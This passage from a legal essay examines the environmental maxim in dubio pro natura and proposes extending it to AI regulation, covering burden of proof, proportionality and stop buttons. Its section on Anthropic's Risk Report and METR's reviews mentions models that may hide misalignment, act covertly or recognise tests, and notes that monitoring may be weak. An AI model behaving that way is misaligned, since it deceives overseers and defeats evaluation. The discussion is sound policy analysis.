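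Peña Chacón sees the study requirement as the first step and precaution as the second, with officials consulting the best available science and then applying precaution where that science doesn't settle the question. The Chamber applied both at once in a 2026 ruling on sand extraction from the Tempisque river. It found that the authorities had no adequate studies and ordered them to produce some. It also invoked precaution because the cumulative effects on the riverbed and wetlands were uncertain.

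The requirement also places a burden of proof on the state. *Acción de inconstitucionalidad No. 22606-2022* (2024), a summary by Mexico's Supreme Court (SCJN), describes a case in which two women challenged a statute that allowed concessions for small farms, holiday housing and tourist cabins in the Ostional wildlife refuge. The Chamber struck down the whole statute because, as Peña Chacón explains, no prior studies justified the lower level of protection. The women did not have to prove that a single cabin would harm the refuge. For the same reason, the Chamber annulled a decree that shrank the Tivives protected zone. It also ordered fewer visitors at Manuel Antonio National Park.

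In principle, the rule covers any public decision that may affect the environment, including a ban. But every measure that Peña Chacón lists as struck down loosened protection. He also notes that the Chamber interrupted its line of case law with three rulings in 2020, on shrimp fishing, tuna fishing and the boundaries of a biological reserve.

### Getting into court

A threshold helps only litigants whom a court will hear. Costa Ricans can bring environmental complaints to the Constitutional Chamber through the *amparo*, a fast, simple and free action to protect constitutional rights. Peña Chacón and González Ballar describe how the Chamber has gradually narrowed access since a 2006 reform strengthened the administrative courts. It now generally requires a direct and gross violation, or a threat of one, that is urgent and easy to verify. In some cases it also looks for proven inaction by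 the state. Peña Chacón and González Ballar consider most of the criteria reasonable but some unclear, and they complain that the Chamber has developed them case by case without collecting them.

These criteria fit badly with a rule about factual doubt, because there is little doubt about harm that judges can verify easily. A pipe discharging into a river will pass the test, but the slow decline of an aquifer may not if experts disagree about it. The Chamber does not transfer cases it turns away, so the claimant has to start again in another court, which may be slower and more expensive. The division is sensible because an ordinary court can hear experts at length, and a summary action is poorly suited to that. Still, it sends many of the disputes for which the maxim seems most useful away from the judges who have done most to develop it.

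### Proportionality

The proportionality test in the second sentence of Principle 5 sets another limit. To apply it, a decision-maker needs at least a rough idea of how likely the harm is. Suppose a mine would bring benefits worth 50 million dollars but would do a billion dollars of damage if it ruined an aquifer. If officials simply compare expected gains and losses, the two are equal when the chance of ruin is 5 per cent, so the mine passes the test at 1 per cent and fails it at 20 per cent. If competent experts give both estimates, the test does not settle the matter, and the first sentence of Principle 5 resolves the doubt in favour of the aquifer.

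This calculation also protects the developer. If even the most pessimistic credible estimate is well below 5 per cent, there is little reason to refuse the project, because the remaining uncertainty does not change the answer. Under the 2017 Costa Rican ruling, however, any doubt about safety is enough to block it. The example assumes that someone can put a price on an aquifer, which is often the most disputed figure.

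Principle 5 is less helpful on the burden of protection, because it compares a project's harm with its benefits but does not require checking whether a lighter restriction would protect nature equally well. Precaution usually includes that check. Olivares and Lucero cite the Chilean jurist Pilar Moraga, who holds that a precautionary measure must be proportionate to the damage it is meant to avoid. The Punjab ban would do well on such a test. It covered 979 of the 8,872 square kilometres studied, the company could apply to build in the adjoining area, and existing plants could continue if they met all the standards. The consultants proposed a review every ten years, and the judges stressed that the government could lift the ban if the groundwater recovered. Restrictions based on factual doubt should be open to this kind of revision.

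### Effects on outcomes

No study seems to have measured how often the maxim changes the result of a case. Legal scholars have collected and classified judgments that mention it, but these collections cannot show what the judges would have decided without it. In the mercury and cement cases, other grounds supported the same result. Súmula 618 may offer the best test because it has a clear date, October 2018. Researchers could compare how often defendants lost in Brazilian state courts before and after that date, in cases where experts could not establish the cause. They would have to account for the many judges who were already reversing the burden before then, and for changes in the cases themselves. Prosecutors who no longer need to prove causation may bring weaker cases, and defendants who expect to lose may settle.

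## Applying the maxim to AI regulation

No court, statute or paper on AI seems to have cited *in dubio pro natura* by name as a basis for AI rules, though an obscure judgment or thesis may have done so. In the nearest explicit use, Vargas-Chaves and colleagues apply the maxim to genetically modified organisms and conclude that it could help with the precautionary principle's lack of institutional legitimacy in complex cases.

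Where AI damages the environment, the maxim needs no adaptation. An official who is unsure whether a data centre will drain an aquifer is in the same position as one who is unsure whether a cement plant will. Brazilian environmental lawyers already write about this side of AI. *Direito e Inteligência Artificial* (Wedy, Hupffer and Weyermüller, 2024) contains fifteen chapters on AI and sustainability, including one on taxing AI's carbon footprint. The maxim has to be extended by analogy when the danger is that a system will misbehave or be misused and harm people.

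Brazil would be an obvious place to draw that analogy, since its courts use the maxim and its legislators have drafted an AI statute, bill 2338/2023. The Senate passed the bill in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. The draft is inspired by the EU's AI Act and sorts systems by risk. In *Regulation of artificial intelligence in Brazil*, Frazão, a member of the commission of jurists that prepared the draft, discusses how the principles of prevention and precaution would work in practice. LAPIN, a Brazilian research group on internet policy, had already made precaution the subject of one of the seven parts of its submission to the commission. Precaution can justify acting on an uncertain risk, but it does not give judges a rule for interpreting ambiguous clauses.

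Jaramillo Romero (2025), in *Los principios del Derecho de la inteligencia artificial*, wants binding legal principles for AI in place of ethical codes and soft law. One is *pro persona*, which here means ranking human interests first, whether or not there is doubt. A judge could turn it into a rule about doubt by borrowing the human rights version of *pro persona*, but even then it would not always favour safety. For example, if a clause is unclear about whether a company may scan private conversations for attempts to build weapons, the user's right to privacy supports forbidding the scans, while public safety supports allowing them.

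### A state duty to regulate

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) make a much fuller argument from precaution in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. They argue that international law obliges states to regulate the risk of human extinction from AI, even though scientists disagree about whether the risk exists.

Druzin and colleagues first try to show that precaution extends beyond the environment. Treaties on chemicals and biotechnology use it, and a World Trade Organization agreement lets members adopt provisional health measures when the scientific evidence is insufficient. Druzin and colleagues think the alarm among leading AI experts is enough to count as a threat of serious or irreversible damage.

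Druzin and colleagues also argue from the right to life. Human rights law places direct obligations on states, not on private AI companies, but a state must also protect people from threats that others create. The UN Human Rights Committee extends this duty to "reasonably foreseeable threats", even if no one dies. In *Daniel Billy v. Australia*, it considered threats to life from sea-level rise ten to fifteen years ahead. The European Court of Human Rights requires states to regulate the licensing, operation and supervision of dangerous activities. Druzin and colleagues infer that states must regulate AI too, but leave open what form the regulation should take.

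The last inference is the weakest. The Committee endorsed precaution in a passage about environmental degradation, climate change and unsustainable development. The European cases involved hazards such as a reservoir close to people's homes. No one disputes that a reservoir can flood, so the uncertainty is about when and how badly. With AI, experts disagree about whether the catastrophe can happen at all. Druzin and colleagues also acknowledge contrary authority, including a 2006 WTO panel that found no authoritative decision by an international court recognising precaution as general or customary law. It is easier to accept a more modest version of their argument, in which precaution permits states to restrict AI and helps them defend the restrictions against trade claims.

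Druzin and colleagues think it logical for AI developers to bear the burden of proving safety, because developers may hold most of the necessary information, but they concede that this reading of precaution lacks sufficient international support. The International Court of Justice declined to reverse the burden of proof in a 2010 dispute over pulp mills. Druzin and colleagues would nevertheless keep AI products off the market until their potential adverse effects are "fully understood". This standard is close to the certainty that Costa Rica's Constitutional Chamber demanded in 2017, and it would probably block every advanced model now in use.

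### Three rules for AI

Environmental courts have used the maxim for several purposes, and an AI version would have to separate them. The three rules below extrapolate from the environmental cases, and no one writing about AI seems to have proposed them as a set.

- **Protective reading:** if a safety duty is still unclear after ordinary interpretation, choose the plausible reading that protects people better.
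- **Developer's burden:** if the evidence about a serious danger is inconclusive, the developer has to prove that the system is safe enough.
- **Least harmful option:** among the available measures, prefer the one that leaves the least risk, provided its costs are proportionate.

Judges could apply the maxim to the EU's AI Act, which will require that people overseeing a high-risk system can interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. Suppose a company runs a thousand copies of one system, and the button stops only the copy on the overseer's screen. If the Act's context and purpose leave it unclear whether "the system" means one copy or all of them, a judge who follows the maxim will choose the more protective reading and require a button that stops them all. The judge could not use the maxim to turn a duty to provide a button into a duty to press it, and should not use it to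 widen a criminal offence, where *in dubio pro reo* protects the defendant.

A rule that places the burden of proof on AI developers also needs a standard of proof. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) distinguishes weak, strong and super-strong precaution. The weak form is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which does not mention the burden of proof. The strong form comes from a statement that 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists signed at Wingspread, Wisconsin, in 1998, and puts the burden on whoever proposes the activity. The super-strong form also keeps the activity on hold until scientific evidence shows that the damage "will not occur". Kaivanto notes that, read literally, this requires 100 per cent certainty, which is more than a criminal court needs to convict. An AI rule should adopt the strong form and specify a standard that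 a careful developer could meet.

A regulator can identify the least harmful option by applying both sentences of Principle 5 to people instead of nature. For an AI model, the options include a delay, a release to a few vetted users, closer monitoring and a ban. The regulator has to compare them individually because, as Kaivanto points out, the loss from intervening by mistake depends on the intervention.

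### Anthropic's risk report

The AI company Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contains the kind of evidence that a developer with the burden of proof might submit. It defends a low estimate of risk with several claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm unnoticed. Another claim is that severe and pervasive misalignment, meaning aims or behaviour the developer did not intend, is very unlikely to have gone undetected. The listed limitations include the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

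Three researchers at METR, which evaluates AI models, examined this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was also that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

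Suppose a regulator had to decide on this evidence whether Anthropic could keep using the models for its own high-stakes work. If Anthropic only had to show that the risk was more likely to be low than not, METR's best guess would probably be enough. If Anthropic had to rule out a high risk with confidence, it would fail. As with the refinery, shifting the burden of proof does little to settle such a case unless the law also sets the standard of proof.

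If Anthropic failed, the regulator would still have to choose a measure. A ban would be hard to justify when the outside reviewers thought the risk was low. Requiring better monitoring would suit the evidence, because material withheld from the public version led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The regulator should also put an expiry date on any approval, since a model that is safe mainly because it cannot do much provides little reassurance about a more capable successor.

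The review is limited evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues call it "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. A regulator who puts the burden of proof on developers would want more independent access than the reviewers had.

METR had more access for a second review, including extensive non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If a law attached duties to such a threshold, the doubt could be about what the threshold means, what the models can do, or both. Protective reading would help only with the threshold's meaning. On the models' abilities, Anthropic would have the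 burden of showing that they were still below the threshold. This seems reasonable if crossing the threshold only triggers extra testing, but less so if it stops the company from using the models.

### A toy calculation

An example with invented numbers shows when factual doubt changes the decision. Suppose an AI system might cause a harm that costs 100, credible estimates of the probability run from 0.5 to 5 per cent, and a restriction would prevent the harm completely. As with the mine and the aquifer, there is a break-even probability, which here is the restriction's cost divided by 100.

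Suppose a restriction would prevent a harm of 100, and experts' estimates of the probability of that harm range from 0.5 to 5 per cent. The expected harm is then between 0.5 and 5. If the restriction costs 2, the break-even probability is 2 per cent, so experts who agree about all the costs can still disagree about whether to restrict. Under a rule that resolves doubt in favour of safety, regulators would restrict. If the restriction costs 10, the break-even probability is 10 per cent, which is above even the most pessimistic estimate. If it costs 0.3, the restriction is worthwhile on every estimate. The rule does not affect the decision in either of these cases.

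Most real restrictions remove only part of a risk. Suppose a staged release costs 2 and prevents 80 per cent of the expected harm, while a ban costs 10 and prevents all of it. The staged release breaks even at a 2.5 per cent probability of harm, which is still within the range of estimates. Moving from the staged release to a ban costs another 8 and prevents the remaining 20 per cent of the expected harm, so it breaks even only at 40 per cent. A regulator who compared all the options would therefore choose the staged release. One who applied the rule only to the ban would reject it and might leave the system unrestricted.

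### Restriction also causes harm

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that precaution "threatens to be paralyzing" because it can forbid regulation as well as inaction. Druzin and colleagues quote the passage from his *Laws of Fear*. Delaying a medical AI system could let patients die whom it would have diagnosed in time, while releasing it too early could kill others through its mistakes, so favouring safety does not decide between delay and release. Sunstein also suspects that supporters of precaution are loss-averse. According to the University of Texas's Ethics Unwrapped, he expects them to focus on the losses a new risk might bring and play down the benefits that controls would prevent.

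The regulator can answer part of this objection by counting the harm from delay as a cost of the restriction. If delay would cost enough lives to raise that cost from 2 to 10 in the toy example, the rule no longer calls for restriction. Sunstein also makes an exception, which he calls the Anti-Catastrophe Principle, for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. Druzin and colleagues apply it to extinction from AI. The principle gives little support to a general preference for restriction, since most AI harms, such as a hiring tool that rejects qualified people, are not catastrophes of that kind.

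Some critics would resolve doubt the other way. Kaivanto quotes the policy writer Adam Thierer, who would allow experiments with new technology unless someone makes "a compelling case" that serious harm will follow. This is also an *in dubio* rule, but it favors innovation.

Kaivanto's own model does not favour either side in advance. It uses the ratio of the expected loss from stopping a harmless innovation to the expected loss from allowing a harmful one. In the toy example, the first error has a loss of 2. The second has a loss of 98 relative to restricting, because the restriction would itself have meant a loss of 2. If *p* is the probability of harm, the ratio is (1 − *p*)/*p* × 2/98, which is about 4 when *p* is 0.5 per cent, exactly 1 at 2 per cent and about 0.4 at 5 per cent. When science cannot distinguish harmful systems from harmless ones at all, the best choice is to restrict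 if the ratio is below 1 and to allow if it is above 1. When science can partly distinguish them, the best choice at intermediate ratios is to wait and monitor.

The AI version of the maxim has two weaknesses. First, it doesn't take into account which error would be larger. In the toy example, restricting wastes 1.5 if the true probability is 0.5 per cent, and failing to restrict loses 3 if it is 5 per cent, so restriction looks sensible. If the highest credible estimate were 3 per cent, failing to restrict would lose only 1, less than the 1.5 that restricting could waste, but the maxim would still favour restriction. Second, the maxim doesn't obviously allow for waiting. Choosing the least harmful option can partly make up for this if the regulator treats a supervised trial as one of the options. Such trials, which regulators call sandboxes, limit how long and how widely a company can test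 a product.

For general-purpose models, though, even a trial may not produce the numbers. In a revised version of the paper, Kaivanto argues that foundation models, general-purpose systems on which developers build many applications, are ill-suited to sandboxes because nobody can credibly identify the losses from the two errors. The same model may help a chemist, a novelist and a fraudster. Not knowing the losses is a serious problem for the toy calculation, which takes both as given. Regulators may do better with narrow measures, such as keeping logs or delaying one risky feature for a month. They can at least estimate the burden of such measures, then ask whether the danger is plausibly large enough to justify it.

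### What counts as safety

"Safety" is harder to define than "environment". Both terms are broad, but environmental statutes name forests and wetlands, and hydrologists can measure a water table. In AI, safety can mean preventing extinction, fraud, discrimination or leaks of private data, and a measure that reduces one danger may increase another. For example, publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, lets outside researchers look for faults but makes the model nearly impossible to recall.

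Even when the risk is extinction, Druzin and colleagues treat keeping control of an AI system and aligning it with human goals as separate problems. They rank an aligned system outside human control above a misaligned one outside human control, but are less sure how it compares with a misaligned system that people can still correct. A rule only to "favour safety" would leave a judge to choose between the uncontrolled but aligned system and the misaligned but correctable one.

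Legislators can reduce this difficulty by naming the harms that count, much as Benjamin named what judges should protect under the Forest Code. California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, defined "critical harm" to include some cases of mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. A narrow definition leaves out many real harms, but other laws can deal with those by ordinary means. Without a narrow definition, both sides in many AI disputes could claim to favour safety.

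### The missing constitutional basis

Brazilian and Costa Rican judges could build on constitutional protection of the environment, but AI safety has no comparable constitutional protection in either country. Benjamin's answer to the charge of activism would therefore be much weaker if a judge used it to defend inventing a maxim for AI, especially if the judge also reversed the burden of proof without a statute.

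The right to life may fill part of the gap. If Druzin and colleagues are right, it obliges states to regulate grave but uncertain threats from AI, and a judge could use it when interpreting a law that implements that duty. It is less useful for an unclear rule about copyright or chatbot advertising, where nobody's life is at stake. States can also choose how to meet the duty, so a government could use licensing and inspections without adopting any rule for resolving doubt.

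A legislature could instead write the three rules into an AI statute, as Costa Rica's legislature did with the maxim in its biodiversity law. Judges would then have clear authority to apply them, and developers would know about their burden before a dispute began. But a statute ranks below the constitution, so a company could still challenge a restriction as a disproportionate limit on its freedom to do business. The next legislature could also repeal the rules.
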